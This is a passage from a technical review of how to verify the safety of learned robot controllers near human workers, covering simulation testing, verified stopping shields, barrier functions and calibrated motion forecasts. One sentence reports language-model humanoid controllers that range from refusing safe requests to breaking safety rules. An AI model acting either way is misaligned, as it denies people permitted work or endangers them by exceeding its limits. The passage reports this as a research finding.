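Recent work on self-driving cars offers more systematic ways to decide when to stop testing. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025), the search stopped after 2,750 tests, when two indicators were satisfied at once. One of them had passed its threshold several times before then, while a separate reference measure showed that the search was still inadequate. *WM-Cov* (2026) stops when recent tests add little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate has a narrow margin of error, and few of the results are simulator errors. A rule like this would suit a robot cell better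 than a fixed number of runs, but meeting it shows only that more tests of the same kind are unlikely to find much, and no amount of simulation proves that a cell is safe.

### Whether the simulated people are realistic

The virtual workers in these studies are crude. Huck's adversarial worker walks at 1.6 metres per second and never runs. The worker in the workflow study can't leave the normal path, and Lesage and Alexander's operator stays in one place throughout each run. Such simulations can easily miss a real hazard.

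Simulations also produce hazards that don't exist. The adversarial method ignores which way the robot is moving, so it can count a contact as dangerous even when the arm is moving away from the person. Huck and colleagues rely on an engineer to replay each case and decide whether it is realistic.

*Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026) gives an idea of how common false alarms can be. The researchers built a simulator from videos that people had filmed while walking through cities. When they replayed the path of the person holding the camera, the simulator counted only 72% of episodes as free of collisions. It recorded collisions with pedestrians in 21% and with fixed objects in 7%, although the people filming had presumably not bumped into others nearly that often. The rate for a factory simulator could be very different, but an engineer who has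 recordings of harmless shifts can measure it by replaying them and counting the collisions.

Simulated people can also make a test too easy by avoiding the robot. In *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026), pedestrians couldn't see the robot during its training, so it had to learn to avoid them. In the tests they could see it, and tended to slow down or give way. This is more realistic for a pavement, but a pedestrian who steps aside may hide a mistake by the robot. A safety test for a factory cell should include workers who don't notice the robot, because workers often need to look at the part instead.

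Some researchers now use language models to stand in for people. *A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) uses them to simulate operators and produce data on human error. It tunes them on real human data, because untuned models may not represent people accurately and can react strongly to small changes that would hardly affect a person. A language model could still be a good source of ideas about what a worker might do, since a bad idea wastes only a few simulation runs. Its estimates of how often workers do these things need checking against data from real people.

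### When the robot's controller is learned

Huck and colleagues assume that the robot is deterministic, so it always responds in the same way to the same human behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for an arm that repeats a fixed program. If it holds, one run is enough to test a behaviour, and replaying that behaviour reproduces any collision it caused.

A learned controller may respond differently to the same behaviour each time, because its camera images vary slightly or because it chooses its movements partly at random. If a certain way of stepping into the cell leads to a collision in 5% of runs, an engineer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision. Testing all 266 sequences in the workflow study this way would take 15,694 runs at just one walking speed and placement. The search also becomes less reliable because a low risk score may be luck, so the program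 should repeat promising behaviours before it drops them.

In recent tests, learned controllers did badly around simulated people. *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested four controllers on 37 tasks, with 100 episodes of each task. The people's movements came mostly from motion-capture recordings, and a script set what they did and roughly when. They might take an object the robot needed, do part of its job, or work on something else nearby.

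| Controller | Task success | Episodes in which the robot hit the person |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 10% | 10.2% |
| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% |
| π<sub>0</sub> | 19% | 20.7% |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% |
| Programmed, without information about the person | 48% | 29.9% |
| Programmed, with full information about the person | 99% | 0% |

The last row shows that the collisions were avoidable. π<sub>0</sub>, a large model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into movements, was the most successful of the learned controllers, but it hit people twice as often as ACT. A company that chose its controller by task success would have picked one of the more dangerous ones. The collision rates include contact of any force, and the tests didn't include a separation-monitoring system that might have stopped the robot. The rates are best read as how often such a system would have to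 catch a mistake.

In *HRIBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated the people as well, using a language model to write the scenarios and another model to turn the descriptions into body movements. They kept only 786 of 2,000 results after checking for faults such as bodies passing through objects. In the "Intruder" tasks, where a person interferes with the robot's work, all three learned controllers succeeded just 10% of the time. They often failed because they carried on with the original plan, and not every failure was a collision. The researchers fixed the timing of each intrusion in advance, which makes the comparison fair, but an adversarial search could look for the worst moment to intrude on each controller.

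*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a video-generating model to look for unsafe robot behaviour. The researchers edited images of a robot's workspace to add hazards, such as a person's hand, and the model predicted what would happen as the robot's controller acted. In the video generated for the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the gripper reached for the block and touched the hand. This is a good way to test dangerous scenes without endangering anyone, but a generated video doesn't measure the force of the contact.

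Language models that choose a humanoid's actions also need repeated tests. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes their behaviour as ranging from refusing safe requests to breaking safety rules, and suggests having a deterministic monitor enforce hard limits.

Retraining adds to the work because a new version of the controller may respond differently to the same worker, including in situations that the old version handled well. Engineers can keep every behaviour that has caused a collision and rerun those cases quickly, but they also need a new search because the new version may have new weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues point out that the HARP-Bench figures don't show how much training the same controller again would change the collision rate.

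The simulated people used in training can also affect the collision rate. In *Attribute-Aware Crowd Generation* (2026), one navigation controller hit pedestrians in 5.1% of episodes after training on crowds from an older generator, and in 2.1% after training on crowds from a new one. Both versions were tested on the older generator's crowds, so familiarity with the test crowds doesn't explain the improvement. A factory team should likewise test a retrained controller on simulated workers from a different source than the ones used in training, and preferably on recordings of real workers too.

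## Constraining a learned controller with a verified stop

Engineers have to test a learned controller again after every retraining, which may happen within a month. To show with 95% confidence that the controller hits someone in fewer than one in a million encounters, they would need roughly three million encounters without a collision each time.

Engineers have two alternatives to relying on tests. They can try to prove that the neural network never commands a dangerous motion, whatever the person does, or they can check each motion it proposes before the arm carries it out. A *safety shield* does this checking and substitutes a safe motion, normally a stop, when a proposed one fails. A shield can be small enough to verify and doesn't have to change when the network does, so it is the more practical choice for most learned controllers.

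### Proofs about the network itself

A proof about a network starts from a set of inputs, such as every position of a worker's hand between 0.2 and 0.4 metres from the gripper, and bounds the outputs that the network can produce for them. As a toy example, take a network that sets the arm's speed *v* in metres per second from the hand's distance *d* in metres:

*v* = max(0, *d* − 0.3) + max(0, 0.3 − *d*)

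The speed *v* must stay below 0.15 while the hand is in that range. Each term lies between 0 and 0.1, so the quick method of bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0.2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 0.1, because the two terms can't both be positive. To prove this, the verification software has to treat distances above and below 0.3 metres as separate cases.

Each unit that switches on or off can double the number of cases a proof has to cover. The controller trained in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) has three hidden layers of 64 units, which is tiny by current standards, yet its 192 units have up to 2<sup>192</sup> combinations, or about 6 × 10<sup>57</sup>. Good software can rule out most of these in bulk, but this gets harder as the set of inputs grows, and here the set has to include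 everything a person might do. A proof also has to bound the commands over many cycles, because after each command the arm moves, the person reacts and the network receives new inputs. The bounds tend to get looser with each cycle.

Thumm and Althoff's controller received the positions of the person's head and wrists as numbers, so an engineer could write down the set of possible inputs. An image-based controller receives pixels instead, and nobody has a usable definition of every image that could show a worker reaching for a screw. Retraining also changes the network, so the engineer has to redo the proof. The main advantage of a direct proof is that it needs no extra computation while the robot runs, but this is little use for large image-based controllers if nobody can produce the proof.

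### Why penalties leave some collisions

A cheaper idea is to train the controller to avoid people by taking away points when it hits someone. In reinforcement learning, the controller then learns to maximize

*E*[*R*] − *λE*[*N*]

where *E* denotes an average over training episodes, *R* is the reward for the task, *N* is the number of collisions and *λ* is the penalty for each.

Suppose the controller loses one point for every time step until it reaches its goal, and going round the worker takes ten steps longer than going straight. The direct route then scores better on average whenever its collision probability is below 10/*λ*, where *λ* is the collision penalty. That threshold is 10% for a penalty of 100 points and 0.1% for 10,000 points. A larger penalty lowers the threshold but never brings it to zero, and a very large one may produce an arm that stays where it is. The average score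 also reflects only what happened in training. If no simulated worker ducked under the arm, no penalty could train the controller to allow for it.

Thumm and Althoff found that a large collision penalty did not improve training for a controller without a shield. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes the same weakness in larger models, where penalties on average cost often leave some violations or make the robot too cautious. Despite its name, ShieldVLA is a training method, not a verified shield. A learned model estimates which situations the robot can still get out of safely. Training rewards task progress in those situations and recovery in all others. This cut the cumulative safety cost by an average of 57% across five benchmarks, which is a good result but still leaves a lot of cost. Better training is still worth having alongside a shield, because a controller that proposes fewer dangerous motions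 triggers fewer stops.

### A stop attached to every motion

Thumm and Althoff's shield makes sure that the arm is at rest before a person can touch it. The controller chooses a new target for the arm's joints five times a second, while the shield runs 250 times a second. In each cycle of 4 milliseconds:

1. The shield takes the next short piece of the *intended motion*, the path towards the controller's latest target.
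2. It attaches a *stopping motion*, which brings the arm to a complete standstill along the same path. The intended motion uses gentle acceleration, but the stopping motion may brake as hard as the manufacturer allows.
3. It computes the reachable set of each part of the person's body for the time until the arm would be at rest. The set starts from the measured position, plus a margin for measuring error, and grows in every direction at 2 metres per second, a bound taken from ISO 13855.
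4. It encloses the body parts and the space that each robot link sweeps through in *capsules*, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules touch only if the shortest distance between their centre lines is no more than the sum of their radii, so a computer can test this very quickly.
5. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule before the arm is at rest, the arm carries out the short piece of intended motion. If any do, the arm follows the last stopping motion that passed the check.

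The safety proof shows by induction that the arm has a verified stop available in every cycle. This is true at the start, because the arm is at rest. If it is true in one cycle, it is also true in the next, whether or not the new motion passes. If the motion passes, the arm follows it for 4 milliseconds and then has the newly attached stop available. If the motion fails, the arm follows the old stop, which the shield has already verified all the way to standstill.

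The old stop can't become unsafe while the arm is following it, because the earlier check allowed for every movement the person could make at up to 2 metres per second until the arm was at rest. This holds whether the worker is reaching for a screw, flinching or trying to get hit. In the notation of the assurance problem, *H* is the set of all movements within the speed bound, including those nobody anticipated.

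This argument doesn't depend on the neural network. Thumm and Althoff had the arm take random actions for the first 5,000 steps of training, and the guarantee still held. This partly solves the problem that a robot learning by trial and error has to try bad actions next to a worker.

### One cycle with numbers

The shield's usefulness depends heavily on how quickly the arm can stop. In an illustrative case, a gripper moves at 0.5 metres per second towards a worker's hand half a metre away. The table compares a light arm that stops in 0.1 seconds with a heavier one that needs 0.4. Each arm completes the 4-millisecond piece of intended motion, then slows to a stop at a constant rate.

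| Contribution to the required gap | Stops in 0.1 s | Stops in 0.4 s |
|---|---|---|
| Hand's travel at 2 m/s | 0.208 m | 0.808 m |
| Gripper's travel | 0.027 m | 0.102 m |
| Measuring error (assumed) | 0.030 m | 0.030 m |
| **Required gap** | **0.265 m** | **0.940 m** |

The light arm passes the check with more than 20 centimetres to spare and keeps working. The heavy arm fails, and can't move towards the hand at this speed until the gap is at least 94 centimetres. The hand's reachable set grows in every direction by 20 centimetres while the light arm brakes, and by 80 centimetres while the heavy arm brakes. If the hand were a single point, the second set would have 64 times the volume of the first, so it is much more likely to overlap the space the robot needs for its task.

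An arm stops sooner when it is moving slowly. With the braking limits in Thumm and Althoff's simulation, a joint takes about 0.225 seconds to stop from its top speed of 2 radians per second, but 0.1 seconds from 0.75 radians per second. The arm can therefore keep working near a person if it moves slowly enough to stop in time.

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, write that shields of this kind let a robot operate about 0.2 metres from a person, as long as the system continuously measures where the person is. Their own version also permits contact below an energy limit. The example cell's low scanner needed about two metres of separation, mostly because it could not detect the worker's arms.

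### The simulated workbench

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation with a six-joint arm mounted on a table. The simulated person's movements came from a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and working with a wrench. To keep the controller from memorizing the recording, they shifted its position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and its start time by up to a second. They trained one controller with the shield and one without, each for 6,000 episodes of up to 20 seconds.

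In one experiment, the arm had to reach a randomly chosen goal, which the person sometimes blocked. The controller without a shield hit the person dangerously in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded one never did. By the end of training, both reached the goal about 65% of the time, although the unshielded controller learned slightly faster.

In the other experiment, the researchers placed the start and goal so that the shortest path went through the person. The unshielded controller collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes later on, and it never learned to get round the person to the goal. The shielded controller did learn this, again without a dangerous collision. Collisions ended the episode, so without the shield the controller rarely got to practise what came next.

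The absence of collisions mainly shows that the software's behaviour matches the proof. One recording with small shifts is a narrow test of human behaviour, and the simulated person didn't react to the robot. The argument for safety under other movements relies on the proof, which covers any movement within the speed bound.

### What the proof leaves out

A person can still walk into a robot that has stopped. This happened in about 10% of the shielded controller's episodes with random goals, and Thumm and Althoff count it as a safe collision. That is reasonable for a smooth arm, but less so if the gripper is holding a hot bolt or a blade.

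The proof also doesn't show that the robot will finish its job. About 25% of the same episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the goal. In a factory, a worker who leans on the table to chat could keep the arm waiting indefinitely, and such delays would give the production manager a good reason to switch the shield off.

The guarantee is also only as good as its assumptions about the equipment:

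- **The person's position.** The shield needs the position of every body part within a known error. If a stack of boxes hides the worker's hand, the shield has no correct starting point for the hand's reachable set.
- **The robot's path.** Thumm and Althoff assume that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Pereira and Althoff, in *Safety Control of Robots under Computed Torque Control Using Reachable Sets*, show how to drop this assumption. They bound the errors in the model of the arm, such as its friction and mass, and enlarge the robot's reachable set by every deviation that these errors could cause. They tested this only in simulation.
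- **The computing time.** A check took 0.5 milliseconds on average on a laptop, well within the 4-millisecond cycle, but the slowest check matters more than the average. In Pereira and Althoff's design, the arm follows the previously verified path whenever a new check isn't finished in time, so a slow check costs some production but doesn't make the arm unsafe.
- **The speed bound.** The 2022 shield assumes that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, and the 2024 version assumes 1.6 for parts approaching the robot. A grabbing hand may exceed both.

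An error in the speed bound also matters less when the robot stops quickly. If the shield's speed bound is 2 metres per second and a hand moves at 3, the hand gets 10 centimetres farther than expected during a 0.1-second stop and 40 centimetres farther during a 0.4-second stop. Some researchers argue that the worst-case sets are usually much too large, because people rarely move anywhere near 2 metres per second, and want to replace them with statistical sets, as in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026).

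### Steering away instead of stopping

The main competitor to the verified stop is the *control barrier function*. This is a function *h* of the state of the robot and its surroundings that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller may let *h* fall, but only slowly as it gets close to zero:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

where *α* is a positive constant. If this condition always holds and *h* starts out positive, *h* never becomes negative. In each cycle, an optimization program looks for the command closest to the controller's proposal that satisfies the condition.

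In the simplest case, *h* is the gap between person and robot minus a minimum of 0.2 metres. With a gap of 0.7 metres and *α* = 2 per second, the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. If the worker stands still, the arm may approach at that speed. If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm must back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. This can be better than stopping, because the arm may find a way round the worker and keep going. But if there is a wall behind the arm, or its motors can't reverse it fast enough, no permitted command exists. A verified stop avoids this problem because the arm only has to be able to brake, and the shield has checked that it can.

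Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built a barrier for speed and separation monitoring and tested it on a UR10e arm. Their *h* is the smallest gap they predict during a full stop, minus 25 centimetres. In a simulation of just over four hours with recorded human movements, the arm completed 41 laps of its task under a conventional speed limit. With a barrier controller that allowed it to leave the planned path, it completed 994 laps but reached only 63% of its assigned points. When the controller kept it near the path, it completed 789 laps and reached 93% of the points.

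This is a large gain in productivity, but the safety evidence is mixed. Parma and colleagues conclude that their method mathematically guarantees safety. In their live test, however, *h* became negative when the person moved quickly towards the robot, and at times the arm was still moving towards the person because it could not reverse at once. A negative *h* doesn't mean that the arm hit anyone, since *h* includes the 25-centimetre margin. But the prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant during the stop, whereas a reachable set allows for a sudden change.

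The optimization program also failed to find a solution in time about once every eight minutes (0.0004% of cycles, at 500 cycles a second). The controller then repeats its last command for 2 milliseconds, which is probably harmless, but a safety argument has to cover it.

Some barrier methods also depend on learning. In *Adaptive Safety-critical Control with Uncertainty Estimation for Human-robot Collaboration*, Zhang, Van and colleagues (2023) designed a controller for when people move accidentally. It uses a neural network to estimate friction and other effects missing from the model of the arm. They tested the controller in simulation, with two spheres representing the person's body. A safety argument that relies on this controller also has to bound the network's estimation error.

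Steering causes a further problem for controllers that learn from demonstrations. When a barrier pushes the arm off its path, the camera image may be unlike any in the training data (an *out-of-distribution input*), and the controller may be unable to recover. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) compared the two approaches on a real arm that sorted red blocks into a box while a person took away green ones. The arm succeeded in 80% of 30 attempts with a shield that only braked along the intended path, and in 43% with a barrier function.

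In three simulated tasks with a ball moving around the table, the averages were 69% and 4%. Römer and colleagues designed the braking shield, and a barrier better suited to these tasks might have done better, but their explanation fits the recorded paths. They also gave the controller no direct information about the arm's speed, so that slowing down wouldn't itself give it unfamiliar inputs. Both methods were fast enough, at 0.20 milliseconds per check for the shield and 0.64 for the barrier.

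### Vision-language-action models near people

*Vision-language-action models*, such as π<sub>0</sub>, are large controllers that work from images and instructions. They typically output a *chunk* of several future actions at once. Römer and colleagues turn the chunk into one smooth path and check the arm's progress along it up to 1,000 times a second. If the shield treated each action as a separate goal, the arm would have to stop at every one or skip some.

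The researchers tested the shield on SmolVLA, which had the highest collision rate of the learned controllers in HARP-Bench. The arm had to take blocks from a person's moving hand, a task that allows gentle contact. They used only this task because SmolVLA performed poorly on the other two, which needed more precision. Without the shield, SmolVLA violated the safety condition in 41% of time steps. The condition fails whenever the arm could reach the person with too much energy, whether or not it does, so the 41% is not a collision rate. With the shield, there were no violations in 30 attempts, and the success rate was 80% instead of 77%.

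Most other results for these models use barrier functions, and most of the obstacles are objects. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added a barrier layer to existing models without retraining them and introduced SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) each describe a newer filter that protects more of the arm and runs on π<sub>0.5</sub>, the successor to π<sub>0</sub>.

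| Filter | Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, obstacles on a table | 76.9% | 8.8% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Simulation, mostly moving objects | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Real arm, object moved by hand | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tests and the definitions of a collision differ. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulation, for example, disturbing an object by one millimetre counts as a collision. But all three show a large improvement that falls well short of ruling out collisions.

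Agarwal and Raghunathan attribute this to the filter estimating the object's shape from camera images, updating its position only every few steps and approximating how the links move. The robot also carries out the controller's original command, which may be the dangerous one, if no command satisfies the barrier condition. This is the most important difference from a verified stop, where a failed check always makes the arm brake. The moving objects in the simulation travelled at 5 centimetres per second, a fortieth of the speed that Thumm and Althoff assume for a hand.

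Wilkinson and colleagues tested their filter with a person present. The filter divides the space around the arm into small cells, marks the occupied ones and computes a barrier function over the free space. The function behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room with every obstacle kept at zero degrees, so it falls smoothly towards zero near any surface. The filter protects the whole arm and whatever it is holding. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way while a real arm put a banana in a bowl. The arm completed the task twice, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout.

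One trial can't establish a low collision rate. The method also works only for obstacles slow enough for the filter's map to track and the arm to avoid. The map updates 40 times a second, so a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 5 centimetres between updates. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026), which extended this kind of barrier to the whole body of a robot arm, states a similar restriction. The filter also clears the area around the banana from the map so that the gripper can pick it up, which means it may clear a hand reaching for the same banana.

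Deciding what the robot may touch is hard for any filter of this kind. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) gets this information from the controller, a vision-language-action model. Some parts of the model reliably locate the object the robot is about to approach, and the filter treats everything else as an obstacle. This is fast enough to follow moving obstacles, and in simulation it did much better than a filter that identified the target only at the start. But if the model's attention shifted from a block to the fingers holding it, the filter could stop treating the fingers as an obstacle. The safety argument would then have to cover the model, which the filter was meant to avoid.

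## Replacing worst-case movement with learned predictions

A shield that allows for a hand moving at 2 metres per second in any direction keeps the robot arm out of a lot of space that the worker will never enter. Someone setting down a part is very unlikely to lunge sideways in the next third of a second. A robot that could predict the worker's next movement could use more of that space, but its safety would then depend on the prediction.

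### When a person stops fitting the model

An obvious danger is a forecast that is confident and wrong. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, dealt with this by making the forecast wider whenever the person did something the model couldn't explain. Their robot was a small quadcopter flying around someone on foot. Its model assumed that people mostly take short routes to a known goal, so the probability of a step *u* was proportional to

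*e*<sup>*βQ*(*u*)</sup>

where *Q*(*u*) is minus the length of the shortest route that starts with that step. If *β* is large, nearly all the probability goes to the direct route. If *β* is close to zero, every direction is about equally likely. Researchers had usually read *β* as a measure of how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues read it as a measure of how well the model fits, and updated it after every observation.

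In a toy version, the person can step straight ahead or sideways, and going sideways makes the route 0.3 metres longer. The probability of a sideways step is about 5% if *β* is 10, and almost 50% if *β* is 0.05. If a robot initially considers these two values equally likely, seeing one sideways step should raise its probability for the low value to 91%. A second sideways step raises it to 99%, and the forecast spreads out in all directions.

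The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying around them. In one set-up, people walked around a coffee spill that the robot's model didn't include. With the adaptive forecast, the quadcopter almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than with *β* fixed at either value. The researchers aimed for a collision probability of at most 1%, but they calculated this for the riskiest moment of a flight instead of the whole flight, which they acknowledge is optimistic. They also assumed that the person does not react to the robot.

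The robot needs time to notice that its model is wrong. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2021) calculated this time for a robot that observed a simulated pedestrian in a bookshop about twice a second. Even if the person moved in the most revealing way possible, the robot took between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds to become 90% sure that its model didn't fit. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.4 metres in 0.9 seconds. The robot took longer if it started out trusting its model, or if it was in a narrow part of the shop, where every available path was consistent with several goals. The same delay could occur in a robot cell fenced on three sides, which is also narrow.

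The same calculation can give the longest time the robot might need, which is more useful for safety. In a simulated junction, a self-driving car had to find out whether an oncoming driver would turn or go straight. When it started with no preference for either answer and committed to one after 0.33 seconds, a guessed time, the cars overlapped by 0.76 metres on average. When it prepared for both possibilities until the calculated worst-case time, they stayed 0.55 metres apart on average.

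Later work mostly replaced the short-route formula with neural networks trained on recordings of people. In the 2018 method, the 1% is correct only if the formula describes people accurately. Newer methods instead set the width of the forecast by measuring how wrong earlier forecasts were.

### A region drawn from past errors

*Conformal prediction* puts a region around a forecast so that the actual outcome falls inside it at a chosen rate. It works with any forecasting model because a less accurate model gets a larger region.

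Suppose a model forecasts where a worker's hand will be in 0.4 seconds, and an engineer compares 19 forecasts with what happened. Most of the errors are small. In ascending order, the last three are 11, 14 and 31 centimetres. For a region that should contain the hand at least 90% of the time, the engineer takes the error at position

*k* = ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

where *N* is the number of comparisons, *α* is the permitted miss rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth error is 14 centimetres. The region is a sphere with that radius around each new forecast.

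The rule works because a new error, ranked with the 19 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 20 places, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of landing in the first 18. This requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that nothing about it makes a large error more or less likely than before. The errors do not have to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

High reliability needs a lot of data. At 95%, the engineer has to use the largest error, 31 centimetres. At 99%, *k* is 20, but there are only 19 errors. In this case, *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the region to infinity, which is correct but stops the robot. A finite region at 99.99% needs at least 9,999 comparisons.

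Many published methods aim for much less. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) forecasts whole-body movement with regions calibrated to 95%. This is good enough for comparing forecasting models, but a system that makes 25 forecasts a second with 95% coverage would be wrong about any given coordinate more than once a second on average.

### From camera images to calibrated spheres

Jakob Thumm and colleagues aimed for 99.99% in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026), which replaces the worst-case human sets in their earlier shield. The pipeline works as follows:

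1. **Pose.** A neural network finds 13 joints of the body in images from two cameras and estimates how uncertain each position is. Combining the two views gives positions in three dimensions.
2. **Forecast.** A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. It also predicts how uncertain each position is.
3. **Calibration.** The software draws a sphere around each predicted joint. The radius is the predicted uncertainty times a factor from conformal prediction, with a separate factor for each joint and time step.
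4. **Check.** The shield joins neighbouring spheres into capsules, adds the thickness of the body, and runs its usual check on the arm's next motion. For times between or after the ten predicted steps, the spheres grow at 2 metres per second.
5. **Monitoring.** Two monitors look for out-of-distribution inputs, one in the images and one in the sequence of poses. Each calculates from the network's gradients how poorly the training data prepared it for the current input.

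When the image monitor raises an alarm, the pipeline replaces the new pose with the one it had forecast for that moment. When the movement looks unfamiliar, or when the last three poses did not all come from accepted images, the pipeline keeps using the previous forecast, which runs out after 0.4 seconds.

Reusing forecasts like this mainly keeps the robot working. If the monitor rejected 5% of images at random and the forecast needed 50 good ones in a row, the pipeline would have no valid forecast 92% of the time. In the tests, reuse cut the rate of unusable pose histories from 16.6% to 12.6% and increased the average position error by only 1.9%. But Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration doesn't cover reused forecasts. This matters most when a worker suddenly crouches, because the old forecast was made while they were still standing.

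The researchers tested the pipeline on Human3.6M, a public set of recordings of people performing everyday activities. They compared several ways of giving the shield its human sets:

| Human sets | Median volume | Dangerous failures in 265 billion placements | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera pose, then 2 m/s in every direction (ISO 13855) | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 1.62 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
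| Forecast, one factor for all joints and times | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 1.91 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Forecast, separate factors | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 9.50 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Forecast without calibration | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 1.61 × 10<sup>−2</sup> |

With separate factors, the median volume is 7.6 times smaller than under the ISO 13855 model. For a sphere, that means a radius of 28 centimetres instead of 55, which is a real gain for an arm working at the same table as a person. The last row is a strong argument for calibration, because the network's own uncertainty estimates were far too small.

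With the single, more cautious factor in the second row, the median volume is still 40% smaller than under the ISO model, and the bound on dangerous failures is about 50 times lower than with separate factors. However, the largest sets are about twice as large as the ISO model's, so the robot would probably stop more often at difficult moments.

### How 265 billion placements become a failure rate

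The bound of 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> dangerous failures an hour is just inside the range for performance level d. It is the product of three numbers:

PFH_D ≤ 900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup> ≈ 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

The first number is 900,000 checks an hour, because the shield checks the arm's motion every 4 milliseconds. The second is the probability that at least one joint leaves its sphere during a forecast. The third bounds the probability that such a miss ends in contact even though the shield had classified the motion as safe.

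To estimate the third number, the researchers replayed the 436 forecasts that had failed in the test at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a simulated robot, and at random moments in a recorded pick-and-place job. Four of the 265 billion placements led to contact, a rate of 1.5 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. That count could be low by luck, so an upper bound with 99.999% overall confidence has to allow for about 21.5 contacts, a rate of 8.1 × 10<sup>−11</sup>.

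Multiplying only the first two numbers gives about 11,700 checks an hour in which some joint is outside its sphere, although many of these are the same error counted again 4 milliseconds later. The low final figure depends on such misses almost never happening where the arm is about to go.

This method counts a miss only if the robot touches someone, which is more lenient than how engineers normally count failures of a laser scanner. They consider a scanner that can no longer detect people to have failed dangerously even if the cell is empty. The risk assessment used to set a cell's required performance level usually accounts for exposure already, so a designer who uses this figure could easily lower the estimated risk twice for the same empty cell.

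### How far the bound carries over to a factory

In the simulation, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk scales with exposure, 30 minutes an hour would give

9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> × 30/2.3 ≈ 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup>

which is more than ten times the limit for level d. Seven or eight extra seconds an hour would be enough to reach the limit. Part of the bound is statistical caution, and the researchers could lower it by running more placements. But even the observed rate of four in 265 billion, with no allowance for luck, would give about 2.3 × 10<sup>−6</sup> at 30 minutes an hour. A worker who shares a table with an arm could easily spend that long in its path.

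The 265 billion placements also contain little human behaviour, because they replay 436 failures, all from one test subject, about 600 million times each. The calibration data came from half the recordings of one other person. Regions calibrated to miss one joint position in 10,000 missed 1.6 in 10,000 on the test subject. This excess is fairly small, but it shows that the two people were not quite exchangeable. The 99.999% confidence accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that a third person moves differently.

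Random placement also makes an odd movement as likely ten metres from the robot as right beside it. In a factory, people probably make odd movements more often beside the robot, because parts jam and fall there.

The researchers removed every movement faster than 2 metres per second because the ISO model they were comparing against assumes people never move faster than that. This makes the comparison fair, but the result doesn't cover faster movements, such as someone grabbing at a slipping part.

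Hardware is a separate problem because the pipeline has a single channel, so one failed camera or computer can disable it. Level d systems often have a second channel that can take over. Partly for this reason, Thumm and colleagues describe their bound as "necessary but not sufficient" for level d. The median processing time was 66 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 13 centimetres, and the researchers leave guaranteeing a maximum time to future work. They also ran the pipeline on a real robot arm with a depth camera, and in every test the arm stopped before the person could reach it.

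### Why forbidden entries are the hard case

Conformal prediction controls the average miss rate over all forecasts, and those made during a forbidden entry are a tiny share of the total. Suppose a worker stands near a robot cell for an eight-hour shift and enters the forbidden area once, for 2.9 seconds. At 25 forecasts a second, the entry accounts for 72 forecasts out of 720,000, or one in 10,000. A system that got all 72 wrong and the rest right would still be correct 99.99% of the time.

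An engineer could calibrate separately for forbidden entries, but would need 9,999 independent examples to get a finite region at 99.99%. With one entry per shift and 250 shifts a year, collecting them would take 40 years. Staged entries would be much quicker to collect but, as with scanner tests, would only show how testers move. About a hundred real entries would support a region at 99%, which is useful for finding out how bad the forecasts are but far too weak for a safety function.

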